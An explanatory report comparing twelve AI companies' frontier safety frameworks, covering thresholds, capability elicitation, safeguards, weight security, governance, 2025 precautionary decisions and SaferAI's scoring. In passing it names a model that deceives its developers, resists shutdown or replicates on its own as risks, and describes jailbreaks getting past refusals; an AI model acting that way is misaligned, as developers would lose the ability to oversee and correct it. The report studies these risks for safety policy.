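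METR sometimes counts an element as present on the basis of a vague sentence. For example, it credits Nvidia with conditions for halting development, but the passage it quotes mentions only "mechanisms to pause development when necessary" and doesn't specify the conditions.

The count also depends on definitions. According to the Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Issue Brief on Thresholds for Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (2025), all frameworks set predefined thresholds, whereas METR finds capability thresholds in only nine. Both can be right, because some frameworks use risk grades that can trigger stronger measures but are not levels of dangerous capability. The table of frameworks in the *International AI Safety Report 2026* shows that Cohere grades harms by likelihood and severity, Nvidia gives each model a risk score from 1 to 5, and Naver sorts its systems into three levels of risk.

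*Emerging Practices in Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Buhl, Bucknall and Masterson, 2025) groups the contents of a framework into three areas: identifying and assessing risks, mitigating them, and governance. A company works in roughly this order. It chooses which dangers to cover, works out how each could come about, and sets a threshold and an alert level that comes before it. Then it tests the model, compares the results with the threshold, adds protections if necessary, assesses the remaining risk and decides whether to go ahead. No framework sets out the steps in quite this way, but the fuller ones contain nearly all of them.

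### Choosing which dangers to cover

Most of the frameworks cover the same few dangers. According to METR's list, eleven of the twelve mention biological or chemical weapons (all but Cohere's) and eleven mention cyberattacks or malware (all but Naver's). Anthropic, however, included cyber operations only as a subject for further study. Eight cover some form of autonomy, such as humans losing control of a system or AI automating AI research.

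The Frontier Model Forum's *Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds for Frontier AI Frameworks* (2025) explains the choice by four features that make a risk suitable for a framework:

- The model adds to the danger, and is not just a substitute for an existing tool such as a search engine.
- The harm could be very large. For comparison, the UK's National Risk Register calls an event catastrophic if it kills more than 1,000 people or does tens of billions of pounds of damage.
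- There is a credible path from the model to the harm, even if the harm is unlikely.
- The harm could be sudden or irreversible, leaving little time to react once it starts.

Biological weapons fit all four well. A model could give a person with few resources abilities that only well-funded states used to have, and nobody can recall a released pathogen. Cyberattacks fit when they hit several critical systems at once. The Forum adds that governments in most countries already recognise such dangers, and some international law covers them, so companies can address them without first settling disagreements between cultures.

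Autonomy is a harder case. The Forum concedes that the risk is entirely novel and that no established method exists for assessing it, so the "credible path" rests mostly on argument. Amazon gives one reason in its own framework for including autonomy anyway. If AI systems could do AI research by themselves, models with dangerous biological or cyber abilities might arrive faster than companies and governments could prepare for them.

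The Forum's six members all had frameworks before it published these criteria, so the criteria partly justify choices the companies had already made. They also exclude harms that are already common but build up case by case. Bengio and colleagues note in the 2026 edition that the frameworks place less emphasis on unlawful surveillance and sexual images made without consent.

### From a threat to a threshold

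"Biological weapons" is too broad a category to test a model against. Companies narrow it by threat modelling, a practice from cybersecurity in which analysts work out who might cause a harm, what steps they would take, and where a model would help. Companies can start from a catastrophe and work backwards to the abilities it requires, or start from what models can do and ask how people might misuse it. The Forum recommends combining the two. The evidence comes from forecasts, expert surveys, studies of earlier technologies and tabletop exercises, in which participants act out a scenario.

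Meta's framework is meant to prevent several outcomes, including the spread of known, medium-impact chemical and biological weapons to people with low or moderate skills. For this outcome, it lists threat scenarios, such as a small group becoming able to carry out complex laboratory procedures consistently. Testers can then look for the abilities that such a group would need from a model.

Google DeepMind similarly derives its thresholds from threats. It identifies the main foreseeable ways a model could cause severe harm, then sets its Critical Capability Levels at the minimum abilities a model would need to cause harm in one of those ways.

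Thresholds for misuse usually specify who the model helps, what they can do with that help, and what the help is compared with. Version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, current in 2025, has much the same CBRN threshold as the October 2024 version and gives an undergraduate science degree as its example of a basic technical background. OpenAI's "High" threshold covers a model that helps a novice create a known biological or chemical threat, and OpenAI compares that help with the tools available in 2021. Amazon asks whether a non-expert could "reliably produce and deploy" a weapon with help beyond what public research and existing tools provide.

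Companies set thresholds for the automation of AI research by comparing the model with their own staff, since there is no attacker to describe. One of Anthropic's thresholds is a model that can fully automate the work of an entry-level, remote-only researcher. OpenAI's is a model that helps its researchers, compared with how they worked in 2024, as much as giving each of them a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant would.

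With a fixed baseline, such as the 2021 tools OpenAI uses, equally capable models are judged the same whenever they come out. Meta, Microsoft and Amazon instead compare a model with what people can already get, which changes as other companies release models. Under this approach, two equally capable models could fall on opposite sides of the same written threshold if one came out two years after the other.

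The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that a moving baseline allows "risk creep", the problem the Report illustrates with its frog comparison. But the Forum warns that a fixed baseline could hold back a careful company while its rivals go ahead with weaker protections, and it leaves open which baseline to use.

### Leaving a margin

Several companies include the kind of buffer Karnofsky suggested. A buffer also helps because models can improve between tests as users and developers find better ways to work with them. Google DeepMind runs "early warning evaluations" with alert thresholds, and Anthropic's 2025 policy required a model to stay "sufficiently far below" a capability threshold for the company to keep using its ordinary protections.

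A margin is useful only if the company tests often enough to notice when a model enters it. Under the same policy, Anthropic had to consider a new full assessment when a model had four times the "effective compute" of the last one it had fully assessed. Effective compute combines the computing power used in training with gains from better methods. Anthropic also had to consider a new assessment after six months of improvements from fine-tuning (further training) and similar techniques. Microsoft runs a preliminary check during training, after training and before release, then at least every six months. Naver aims to evaluate its systems every three months, or sooner if performance has increased sixfold.

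Most of these schedules begin with cheap automatic tests. If a model does poorly on them, the company can stop there and save the slow, expensive work for models that look more capable. G42 also presumes a model safe if it scores below another company's model that has conclusively been found to be under the threshold. This saves effort, but it relies on the other company having tested its model properly.

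### Drawing out a model's abilities

An ordinary test can badly underestimate what a model can do. Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, and a model that refuses every question about pathogens will score zero however much it knows. An attacker might get past the refusals with a cleverly worded prompt, known as a jailbreak, and a thief with a copy of the weights could train the refusals away.

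"Capability elicitation" means testing a model with such obstacles removed. The company tests a version with its refusals reduced or removed, and may fine-tune it to do better at the task. The company also gives the model tools a real attacker could obtain, such as web search, a way to run code, and "scaffolding", which is software that lets a model plan and carry out a long task in steps. Microsoft commits to matching its elicitation effort to the resources of the attackers in its threat model.

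Anthropic's 2025 policy tells testers to assume that jailbreaks and theft of the model's weights are possible. According to OpenAI, any single round of elicitation gives a lower bound on what a model may do in the real world, because users may later discover techniques that the testers did not have. A score slightly below a threshold is therefore weak evidence that the model is safe.

Comparing the results with the threshold takes judgement, because a test produces a percentage of correct answers or a grade for a written plan, while the threshold is worded in terms of "significant" or "meaningful" help. At OpenAI, an internal Safety Advisory Group reviews the evidence and makes recommendations to the company's leadership. xAI and Magic make the comparison more mechanical by using scores on benchmarks, which are standard sets of test questions. For example, xAI's condition for release is that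 the model answers fewer than one in twenty of a set of restricted biology and chemistry questions. This is easy to check, but it measures how reliably the model refuses those questions rather than what it is able to do.

### Security, safeguards and stopping

Companies require stronger security for a model's weights as its abilities grow, because the other protections do not work on a stolen copy. They usually define the level of security by the attacker they want to keep out.

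Anthropic's ASL-3 standard requires the company to protect model weights against theft by criminal groups, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and most of its own employees. The standard covers state programmes only if they use broad, untargeted methods. Google DeepMind recommends security level 2 for models that reach its CBRN and cyber thresholds, and level 4 for one that could fully automate the work of its AI researchers. It adds that the whole industry would have to adopt level 4.

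For a model that the public can use, companies combine refusal training, filters, account monitoring and sometimes user vetting. The Key Update shows why they need more than one layer. In developers' own figures for major models released up to July 2025, attackers using inputs designed to get around a model's safeguards still succeeded about half the time when they had ten attempts.

Anthropic's 2025 policy has the clearest account of what happens when the required safeguards are not ready. The company first looks for a temporary substitute that gives the same assurance, such as blocking some answers, switching to a weaker model for one subject, or keeping the weights on an isolated network. If no substitute works, it withdraws the model and replaces it with one below the threshold. If the problem is security, it deletes the weights. In the meantime, it does not train models of equal or greater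 ability.

METR counts halting deployment and halting development separately because they address different dangers. Keeping a model off the market prevents customers from misusing it but doesn't stop anyone from stealing it. A model that learned to deceive its developers would also be a problem before its release. G42 restricts deployment if its safeguards for users fall short, and pauses further development of the model's abilities if its security falls short. Amazon promises not to deploy a model whose risks it cannot adequately mitigate, but METR found no matching condition for halting development.

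### What risk remains, and who decides

The Frontier Model Forum describes a further threshold that applies after mitigation, when a company judges whether the residual risk is low enough to deploy the model or continue training it. Microsoft requires the risk to be reduced to medium or lower. OpenAI asks whether its safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk, while Amazon asks whether they "appropriately mitigate" it. Companies use these limits to decide whether to deploy a dangerous model, and they word them more loosely than their capability thresholds.

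A safety case can make the judgement more explicit. At Google DeepMind, when a model has reached a Critical Capability Level, staff develop and test safeguards, then write an argument that the safeguards have reduced the likelihood of severe harm to an acceptable level. An internal governance body must find the argument adequate before the company releases the model. If findings from monitoring after release materially change the argument, staff submit a new version for review.

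*Safety cases* for AI are still at an early stage. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) argued that developers could already build rudimentary ones from existing frameworks, but that more capable future systems would probably require significant research breakthroughs. According to the Key Update, several leading developers now refer to safety cases in their frameworks, though few companies use them and experts disagree on whether they suit general-purpose AI. OpenAI and Anthropic use pairs of internal reports for a similar purpose, one on what the model can do and one on whether the safeguards are good enough.

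The last step is a decision by the company's own leaders. At OpenAI, the chief executive or a delegate decides whether to deploy and may accept the remaining risk. Cohere's chief executive delegates the decision to the chief scientist, and at Naver the board or its risk committee makes the final decision. METR quotes no framework that gives anyone outside the company the power to block a release.

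Companies mostly rely on internal checks for accountability. Anthropic's "Responsible Scaling Officer" oversees its policy, and staff can report breaches to the officer anonymously. Some companies also involve outsiders. Anthropic promised to commission a review about once a year of whether it had followed its main procedures, though not of whether the results were good. G42 plans an annual external review of its framework. OpenAI says it will use independent testers for some models when testers are available and it considers deeper testing worthwhile.

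All twelve companies also expect to revise their frameworks. OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Amazon promise to review theirs at least once a year, while Naver says only that it will keep its framework up to date. Revision is sensible because methods for testing models change quickly, but it also lets a company move a threshold that one of its models is about to reach. A public record of changes makes such a move easier to spot. Anthropic promised to publish each new version before it takes effect, along with a log of changes.

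Three companies have kept a form of the escape clause that Karnofsky proposed. If another company releases a similarly capable model without comparable protections, OpenAI may lower its own requirements. It must first confirm that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It must also announce the change and remain more protective than the other company. Anthropic's 2025 policy had a similar clause, and the company promised to push for regulation if it used the clause. Google DeepMind has a broader version, saying that whether it adopts its protocols at all may depend on whether others adopt similar ones.

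### Three precautionary decisions in 2025

The precautionary decisions that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind took in 2025 show how the procedure works when the test results are unclear.

Anthropic's *System card* (2025) for Claude Opus 4, released in May 2025, covers a wide range of biological tests, including virology tasks, questions about biological weapons, red-teaming by experts, and attempts to get around companies' screening of synthetic DNA orders. The test closest to a real attack was an uplift trial on acquiring a biological weapon. According to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Human uplift trials* (2025), groups of eight to ten people had up to two days to write a complete plan for acquiring a weapon. The control group had only basic internet resources, and the other participants could also use a version of Claude without its safeguards. The consulting firm Deloitte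 graded the plans against a detailed list of the necessary steps.

The results were mixed. The Stack, a technology news site, quotes Anthropic's finding that red-teamers testing Claude Opus 4 saw "substantially increased risk in certain parts of the bioweapons acquisition pathway". But the model made critical errors that would have stopped many people from succeeding in practice. On short computational biology tasks, it did about as well as the previous model, Claude Sonnet 3.7, and could not complete them consistently even with specialised tools.

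The trial is better evidence than a quiz because it measures what people achieve with the model. Its two large limitations are that a few unusually able participants can change the result in groups of eight to ten, and that writing a good plan is much easier than carrying it out in a laboratory. In July 2025 the Future of Life Institute found no comparable trial at the six other developers it checked, including OpenAI and Google DeepMind.

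Anthropic wrote that it had not determined whether Claude Opus 4 needed ASL-3 protections. It applied them anyway because its policy required them unless the company had shown that a model was far enough below the threshold. It had shown this for Claude Sonnet 3.7 but could not for Claude Opus 4. In the announcement, Anthropic also called the decision "proactive" and noted that the policy allows more protection than a model is known to need, so it presented the step partly as a duty and partly as a choice.

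The rule applied only to some new models. Anthropic kept Claude Sonnet 4, a smaller model released alongside Claude Opus 4, under the ordinary ASL-2 standard.

The new safeguards were meant only to block help with the long series of steps involved in making a CBRN weapon, not isolated facts that anyone can look up, such as the chemical formula for sarin. Anthropic trained classifiers, which are programs that check what users ask and what the model answers, to block this help. It was mainly worried about "universal" jailbreaks, which let an attacker extract such help repeatedly. It paid outside researchers to find weaknesses in the classifiers.

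To protect the weights, Anthropic used more than 100 security controls, including a rule that two people must authorise access. It also began to limit how quickly data could leave the systems that store them. The weights of a large model take up so much space that copying them through a slow connection would take a long time, and the unusual traffic could reveal the theft. Acting at a margin before the threshold gave Anthropic time to prepare these measures, which it expected a model soon after Claude Sonnet 3.7 might require.

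OpenAI made its first decision of this kind with ChatGPT agent, a system that can browse the web and use a computer for its user. OpenAI treated it as "High" in biology and chemistry, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the system could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. The OpenAI system card for GPT-5 gives the same reason in almost the same words for gpt-5-thinking, a reasoning model, and cites ChatGPT agent as the precedent. METR quotes OpenAI's assessment, made before the ChatGPT agent decision, that its deep research tool was "on the cusp" of being able to give novices such help before mitigation.

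Under OpenAI's framework, a model at the High level needs safeguards before release and stronger security during development. OpenAI said it treated gpt-5-thinking as High as a precaution, so the same requirements applied as if it had found that the model had crossed the threshold. The choice also follows from the company's view that its tests give only a lower bound on a model's capability, since a lower bound near the threshold cannot show that the model is below it.

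Google DeepMind's case concerned its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think model. Bengio and colleagues write in the 2026 edition that some developers' new models had "triggered early warning alerts" during 2025. This probably refers at least partly to Google DeepMind, the only company in that edition's table with alert thresholds.

The three cases fit the asymmetry Karnofsky described, in which a poor score on easy questions can rule out serious danger but a good score cannot prove it. A company that waited for more realistic experiments to show whether a model is dangerous might release several more capable models before it had an answer.

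Acting without proof also had relatively minor downsides here. Anthropic reported that its classifiers added only moderate computing costs and would occasionally block legitimate questions. If it later concluded that Claude Opus 4 was below the threshold, it could remove the protections. All three companies could still release their models with the extra safeguards. These cases therefore show that the companies would accept some downsides on uncertain evidence, but not whether they would give up a release or stop training on equally uncertain evidence.

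## How the frameworks differ in scope and precision

All twelve companies promise to look for dangerous abilities and respond to what they find, but they disagree about which dangers matter, how to recognise them and what to do next. The table below condenses Bengio and colleagues' comparison of the twelve frameworks in the February 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report. Its last column gives only the strongest response they list for each company.

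| Company | Risks covered | Thresholds | Strongest response listed |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Biological and chemical; cyber; AI self-improvement | High, Critical | Halt development until safeguards meet the Critical standard |
| Anthropic | CBRN; automated AI research; cyber (under assessment) | AI Safety Levels 1 to 3, with higher levels undefined | Meet the ASL-3 standards |
| Google DeepMind | CBRN; cyber; manipulation; automated AI research; misalignment | Critical Capability Levels, with earlier alerts | Mitigations, including security level 2, 3 or 4 |
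| Meta | Cyber; chemical and biological | Moderate, High, Critical | Stop development |
| Amazon | CBRN; cyber; automated AI research | Critical Capability Thresholds | No public deployment without mitigations |
| Microsoft | CBRN; cyber; advanced autonomy | Low, Medium, High, Critical | Further review and mitigations |
| Nvidia | Cyber; CBRN; persuasion; unlawful discrimination at scale | Model risk scores 1 to 5 | Approval by an independent committee |
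| Cohere | Malicious use; harm in ordinary use | Likelihood and severity, from Low to Very High | Extra mitigations suited to the use |
| xAI | Malicious use, including CBRN and cyber; loss of control | Scores on public benchmarks | Heightened safeguards |
| Magic | Cyber; automated AI research; autonomous replication; biological | Scores on benchmarks | Further tests and protections, or a halt to development |
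| Naver | Loss of control; misuse | Low risk, Risk identified, High risk | Do not deploy |
| G42 | Biological; cyber; autonomy and manipulation | Levels 1 to 4 | Maximum safety and security measures |

The companies' own documents are sometimes more complicated than these entries. For example, Bengio and colleagues write that a model at OpenAI's High level needs both security controls and safeguards. In version 2 of OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), this is true for biology and cybersecurity, but a model that reaches High in self-improvement needs only the security controls. The entry for Anthropic leaves out the company's promise to delete a model's weights if it cannot secure them.

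### Which risks each company covers

Nearly every framework covers biological weapons and cyberattacks, so the frameworks differ mostly in which other risks they include. Six companies cover all four kinds of CBRN weapon, while OpenAI sets thresholds only for biological and chemical ones. In April 2025 it moved nuclear and radiological weapons to its "Research Categories", which it studies further before deciding whether to set thresholds. OpenAI explains that the expertise needed to build a nuclear weapon is classified, that fissile material is hard to get, and that nobody can fully study the problem outside a classified setting. The decision mostly reflects what the company can test, since it does not dispute how severe the harm would be.

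OpenAI removed persuasion from its framework, arguing that it needs society-level solutions and does not fit the framework's definition of severe harm. A few months later that same year, Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to version 3.0 of its framework. Nvidia's and G42's frameworks also cover manipulation.

The frameworks differ partly because companies define "severe" harm differently. OpenAI means harm that kills or gravely injures thousands of people or costs hundreds of billions of dollars. According to SaferAI's study of the twelve frameworks, by Stelling, Murray and colleagues, xAI uses a much lower threshold of more than a hundred deaths or over $1 billion in damage from weapons of mass destruction or attacks on critical infrastructure. A cyberattack on critical infrastructure that did $20 billion of damage and killed nobody would be well above xAI's threshold but well below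 OpenAI's.

Cohere and Nvidia include harms that the others leave to separate policies. Cohere covers malware and child sexual exploitation, as well as failures in ordinary use, such as illegally discriminatory results or insecure code. Nvidia includes unlawful discrimination at scale. These harms are much more likely than an engineered epidemic, and a business that buys Cohere's models may care more about them. They would not qualify under OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks, which both require that a harm be immediate or impossible to remedy.

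The companies' frameworks also differ in whether they cover loss of control. Meta's 2025 framework covers only misuse by people. The Center for AI Policy found this strange, because experts expected AI agents, which act with little supervision, to be a major trend that year. Google DeepMind's framework includes thresholds for misalignment, meaning a model that pursues aims its developers did not intend. But Stelling and colleagues point out that the company calls these thresholds "exploratory" and sets no criteria for how much of this risk it would accept.

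OpenAI's treatment of autonomy is similarly easy to misread, because a new section can mean a weaker commitment than before. Bengio and colleagues report that several developers added sections on manipulation, misalignment and autonomous replication in 2025, and they cite OpenAI's framework as an example. That framework gives autonomous replication a separate heading but makes it a Research Category, whereas the previous version covered it under "Model Autonomy", a category with full thresholds. OpenAI says it will promote the subject to a full category if a model proves able to survive, spread and resist shutdown on its own.

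### Different thresholds, different duties

Most of the companies define their thresholds by what a model can do. For biological risks, the Frontier Model Forum's *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (2025) describes this choice as a compromise between accuracy and ease of measurement. Meta instead starts from the catastrophes it wants to prevent, and tests how far a model would help someone carry out a scenario leading to one. Meta (2025) argues that outcomes are a more lasting basis for thresholds than capabilities, because models change quickly while the disasters people want to avoid stay much the same. This approach also avoids treating a model as dangerous merely because it knows a lot of biology, since that knowledge also has medical uses. The disadvantage is that the company has to judge a whole chain of events, including what a malicious group could do without the model.

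xAI and Magic use benchmark scores, which are the easiest thresholds for an outsider to understand. Their scores lead to different things, though. At Magic, crossing the threshold can lead to more demanding tests for dangerous abilities, so the benchmark works partly as an alarm. For xAI, a score can be the condition for release itself.

Nvidia and Cohere grade risk more broadly. According to Stelling and colleagues, Nvidia defines risk as likelihood times severity times "observability" and scores it from 1 to 5. Cohere rates likelihood and severity in the setting where a customer will use the model. In principle, this is closer to a real risk assessment than a capability threshold is. But an outsider learns little from a score of 4 unless the company also explains what a model must do to receive it. Stelling and colleagues could not find a clear connection between Nvidia's formula and specific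 ways harm might happen.

The names of the levels can mislead anyone comparing companies, because "High" has different consequences at each. OpenAI can release a model rated "High" once it has sufficient safeguards. Meta will not release one unless it first reduces the risk to Moderate. Microsoft requires further review and mitigations, and Naver does not deploy models it rates "High risk."

OpenAI and Anthropic have both left details of their highest levels for later. OpenAI has not specified the safeguards a Critical model would need, and promises to halt further development until it has. In the 2025 version of its policy, Anthropic had not yet defined the levels above ASL-3. OpenAI's framework is clearer about what happens if a model reaches the highest level before the company has finished its plans.

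Companies' planned responses to an unmanageable model also differ. Bengio and colleagues highlight the difference between deleting a model's weights and only pausing development. A company that pauses still has a copy of the weights that somebody could steal, and managers can resume the work whenever they decide the problem is solved. Deletion permanently removes that copy, but the company loses an expensive model that might have been safe to use later. OpenAI promises a halt at the Critical level but, as Stelling and colleagues note, does not say whether it would withdraw a model already in use.

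The International AI Safety Report also mentions how often companies test. Anthropic, Naver and Microsoft give dates or amounts of progress after which they test again. OpenAI instead runs automated tests on every model covered by its framework before deployment, and on an existing model if it significantly changes the model's use, for example by letting customers fine-tune it. Meta evaluates an early version during training and "typically" repeats the tests near the end. Testing before release makes sense because the company must then decide whether to release the model. It is less useful if the model becomes more dangerous afterwards because users find better tools for it, since no new release would trigger another test. OpenAI promises to watch for such developments and reassess its tests "as needed", which leaves the timing up to the company.

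Buffers, the safety margins before a threshold, differ in the same way. OpenAI sets an "indicative threshold" for each automated test, a score that suggests a model may have reached the real threshold, and starts work on safeguards when a model seems likely to cross. Meta first checks whether a model has all the abilities that a scenario would require. If it does, Meta runs harder tests; otherwise, training continues. Neither company gives a number for these margins in its description of them, so outsiders cannot tell how wide they are. Meta explains that it cannot yet define fixed scores that would be decisive.

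### One model under four frameworks

A hypothetical case shows what these differences mean in practice. Suppose a company has trained a model and wants to offer it to the public. Careful tests on a version that does not refuse requests show that it can help people with a basic technical background make a known biological agent, something they could not do with older tools. The agent is dangerous but not among the most dangerous. The model cannot invent new pathogens or run a laboratory by itself.

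This finding matches OpenAI's High threshold for help to novices almost word for word. The company must then secure the model to its High standard and have safeguards against misuse in place before anyone outside the company can use it. It does not have to stop training, because the finding falls short of the Critical level, which requires a model that can either help experts develop a highly dangerous new threat or complete the whole production process without human intervention.

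OpenAI's procedure is fairly detailed. Staff send the test results to the Safety Advisory Group, which can find that the model has crossed the threshold or ask for deeper research. A second report lists the ways someone could cause the harm, the safeguard against each, how well the safeguards work and what risk remains. The group can then ask for more tests, or it can recommend release, a more limited release or stronger safeguards. OpenAI has promised to publish information about the safeguards, though it may redact or summarise it.

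OpenAI's framework leaves open the most important decision, which is whether safeguards are good enough. They must "sufficiently minimize" the risk, but OpenAI does not say how often an attacker may succeed before they fall short. It gives examples of safeguards but says they are not a definitive checklist. Outside experts test the safeguards only if the company thinks this is warranted and good testers are available. Leadership can reject the advice of OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group and, according to Stelling and colleagues, can decide without the group's participation. A committee of the board supervises these decisions, and the board can reverse them.

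OpenAI must do a good deal before releasing a model it treats as High capability, but two reasonable people could read its framework and disagree about whether the work was good enough. When OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High without firm evidence, that decision made safeguards necessary, but whether they were adequate was a separate judgement.

Meta's list of outcomes includes the spread of medium-impact weapons to less skilled people. Meta classifies a model as Critical if it would "uniquely enable" one of the scenarios leading to that outcome. Its glossary defines this as meaning that the scenario would not occur without that particular model.

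If the model is the first of its kind, the test is probably met. Meta must pause development, restrict access to a few experts, and try to bring the risk down to Moderate. It also investigates whether other obstacles would prevent the catastrophe, since a group that can follow a laboratory protocol might be unable to obtain the materials. If Meta finds such an obstacle, it adds a new scenario to the framework and tests the model again, and the model can drop to High. If not, Meta keeps development paused until it finds adequate mitigations.

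This is stricter than OpenAI's response to the same finding. The extra investigation is also sensible, because a model that removes one of several obstacles may not make an attack possible. But it lets Meta reclassify a model by rewriting the list of scenarios after seeing the test results. An outsider would struggle to tell whether an obstacle was real or just convenient for Meta.

Suppose a competitor already sells a model with the same ability. The scenario could then occur without Meta's model, so on a literal reading Meta's model is not Critical. It could still be High, which requires "significant uplift", and Meta would then not release it. But Meta defines an uplift study as a comparison with existing resources, including existing AI models, so a model that adds little to what the competitor offers could be rated Moderate, which permits release. Soon after Meta published the framework,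 the Center for AI Policy objected that the meaning of "uniquely" was unclear. Meta later dropped the word, and the test in its *Advanced AI Scaling Framework v2* is whether a model would "substantially contribute" to a scenario.

The competitor's model would not change OpenAI's classification, because OpenAI compares its models with the tools available in 2021. But the Safety Advisory Group considers the risk that other companies' models already pose when it decides whether safeguards are sufficient. OpenAI may also lower its requirements, under conditions it has set itself, if a competitor releases a comparable model without comparable protections.

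Under xAI's framework, the finding would not determine whether the hypothetical model passes, because the company's one-in-twenty limit on answers to restricted questions measures refusals. A very capable model could pass if xAI trained it to refuse or filtered its answers. The limit is a clear rule about one safeguard, which neither OpenAI nor Meta offers, but it does not show how the model responds when a determined user asks the same question in fifty different ways.

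xAI also promises heightened safeguards for scenarios such as terrorism, but Stelling and colleagues found that it commits to little beyond that. If the risk is "material and unjustifiable", the company "may temporarily fully shut down the relevant system". The word "may" means that xAI could leave the system running without breaking its promise. A company that follows its framework to the letter could release this model with good filters, release it with filters that are good only on the chosen questions, or withdraw it.

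Nvidia's framework mainly determines who must approve a model's risk assessment. A model that could help a novice cause severe harm would presumably get a high risk score, but Bengio and colleagues list no rule that ties such help to a particular score. At a score of 3, engineers document the mitigations and test results, which are reviewed periodically. A score of 4 requires a detailed risk assessment and approval from the business unit's leader. At a score of 5, an independent committee, such as Nvidia's AI ethics committee, must approve the assessment.

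None of the entries for Nvidia's five scores requires the committee to refuse approval or specifies what safeguards a model needs to be approved. A good committee would probably demand strict safeguards anyway, but Nvidia could follow every step and still release a model with weak ones. The score therefore matters, because the difference between a 4 and a 5 determines whether the person approving the model is also responsible for the business that wants it.

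The same finding leads to mandatory safeguards at OpenAI, a halt or possibly a release at Meta, a test of refusals at xAI, and a request for approval at Nvidia. None of the four frameworks sets a maximum probability that someone will use the released model to make the agent. OpenAI's and Meta's frameworks do make it much clearer when the company has to act, which is a large part of the purpose of an if-then commitment.

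### How SaferAI measured precision

Stelling and colleagues tried to turn comparisons of this kind into scores. Their study, first published in December 2025 and revised in March 2026, grades the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria taken from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The criteria fall into four groups with equal weight:

- Risk identification covers known dangers, the search for unknown ones, and models of how harm could happen.
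- Risk analysis and evaluation covers how much risk a company will accept, and the thresholds that follow from this.
- Risk treatment covers security, safeguards and continued monitoring.
- Risk governance covers who decides, who can object, and who checks.

A framework gets 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100% on each criterion. Zero means the company does not mention the subject, 50% means it covers the subject adequately but with important gaps, and 100% means it could hardly do better. The steps are smaller at the ends because the researchers thought it important to distinguish a brief mention from none. Within each group, more important criteria have more weight. In a few places a company can earn points in either of two ways, for example by proving that its security is sufficient or by having outsiders verify it.

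For example, OpenAI's score for risk identification is a weighted average of three parts. It received 75% for covering the main risks in the research literature and 50% for explaining what it left out, which average to about 63% for the first part. It received 0% for looking for unknown risks and 18% for modelling how harm happens. The weights are 40%, 20% and 40%, so the score is 0.4 × 63 + 0.2 × 0 + 0.4 × 18, or about 32%. OpenAI's other group scores were 28%, 38% and 35%, and its total of 33% is the average of all four.

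Anthropic scored highest, at 34%, followed by OpenAI, G42 (24%), Meta (21%) and Google DeepMind (20%). Microsoft and Amazon each scored 18%, xAI and Nvidia 16%, Magic 11%, Naver 10% and Cohere 8%. The median was 18%.

These scores are low, but they are measured against a demanding standard. To score 100% on risk tolerance, a company would have to state a limit such as a less than 1% chance per year of more than $500 million in damage, and no company does. Eight of the twelve companies score 10% or less for quantifying their capability thresholds. None scores above 10% for quantifying its safeguards against misuse, which could mean promising that jailbreaks will succeed less than 1% of the time. This agrees with the worked case, where the level of protection was the vaguest part of every framework.

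Companies were more precise about security than about safeguards against misuse. Amazon earned the highest security score, 74%, with a description of nearly three pages that names specific encryption standards. The highest score for safeguards against misuse was 40%. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can draw on decades of cybersecurity practice, whereas nobody has comparable experience preventing the misuse of general-purpose AI models.

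The "peer ceiling" is the score an imaginary framework would get if it combined the best practice found for each criterion. It is 54%, three times the median. Because at least one company has already written down each of these practices, the ceiling is strong evidence against the argument that companies cannot be more specific yet. The ceiling is highest for governance, at 75% against a median of 20%, so companies could probably improve a lot there by copying one another. For risk analysis it is only 39%, which suggests that good methods may not exist yet.

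Still, a company that makes an ambitious promise does not always expect to have to act on it. On 16 of the 65 criteria, the best score went to a company outside the five that the study treats as leading in capability: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI. Smaller developers may have better ideas. Stelling and colleagues also suggest that these companies may face less pressure to carry out what they publish, which makes strong wording less risky for them.

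The revision changed the overall results little. In December, Anthropic had 35%, the median was 18.5% and the ceiling was 52%. The researchers raised OpenAI and Google DeepMind three points each on risk analysis and lowered Meta three. The ceiling for risk analysis rose from 30% to 39%, and because risk analysis is a quarter of the total weight, this accounts for the two-point rise in the overall ceiling. SaferAI had already made a larger change after its first ratings, from October 2024, which also counted research papers and model cards. The later study counts only the frameworks, which is fairer to companies that publish less and keeps the focus on standing promises instead of one-off good work.

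The revised study also covers two companies that rewrote their frameworks while the researchers were grading them. In February 2025, xAI promised to have outsiders test its safeguards and to notify law enforcement immediately in certain cases. By August, it had dropped the first promise and changed the second to "we may notify". Google DeepMind's earlier version gave doubling the 2020 to 2024 pace of AI progress as an example of dangerous acceleration. Version 3.0 refers only to "historical rates" and replaces the names of three internal councils with "appropriate governance function".

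Google DeepMind's revision made its framework broader but less exact. It added manipulation as a risk and expanded the treatment of misalignment, so a table of covered risks would show only an improvement. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company may have learned that its old thresholds were badly chosen, but neither company explained its changes well enough for outsiders to tell.

The study acknowledges several limits. It grades only what companies publish, and a company may do more or less than it writes. Its criteria come from older industries, and frontier AI may need methods that those industries never developed. The study cannot show that a practice that suits one company would work at another. Ratings could also encourage "safetywashing", in which a company improves its document without improving its conduct.

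The scoring also depends on judgement. One researcher graded the first three groups of criteria and another graded governance, then two colleagues reviewed the results and the team discussed disagreements. All of them used a risk management scheme that SaferAI had developed. The wide steps in the middle of the scale can also hide real differences. OpenAI and xAI both get 50% for their policies on stopping development, although OpenAI writes that it will halt development and xAI writes that it "may" shut a system down. Large gaps, such as Anthropic's 34% against Cohere's 8%, are probably meaningful, but a gap of two or three points is not a good reason to prefer one framework to another.

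### What variety is good for

A defender of the companies could argue that this variety is healthy, because nobody knows the best way to manage these risks and companies that all adopted the same method in 2025 would discover its faults together. Bengio and colleagues attribute the differences partly to the early stage of the field. Stelling and colleagues agree that flexible wording may be appropriate if a framework is mainly meant to help a company learn.

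There is some evidence that companies try different approaches and adopt the good parts of one another's frameworks. OpenAI acknowledges in its 2025 framework that its paired reports on capabilities and safeguards parallel Anthropic's, and that Meta's framework partly inspired its criteria for choosing risks. Meta had published those criteria only two months earlier. OpenAI kept all four and added a fifth, that the company must be able to measure the ability in question.

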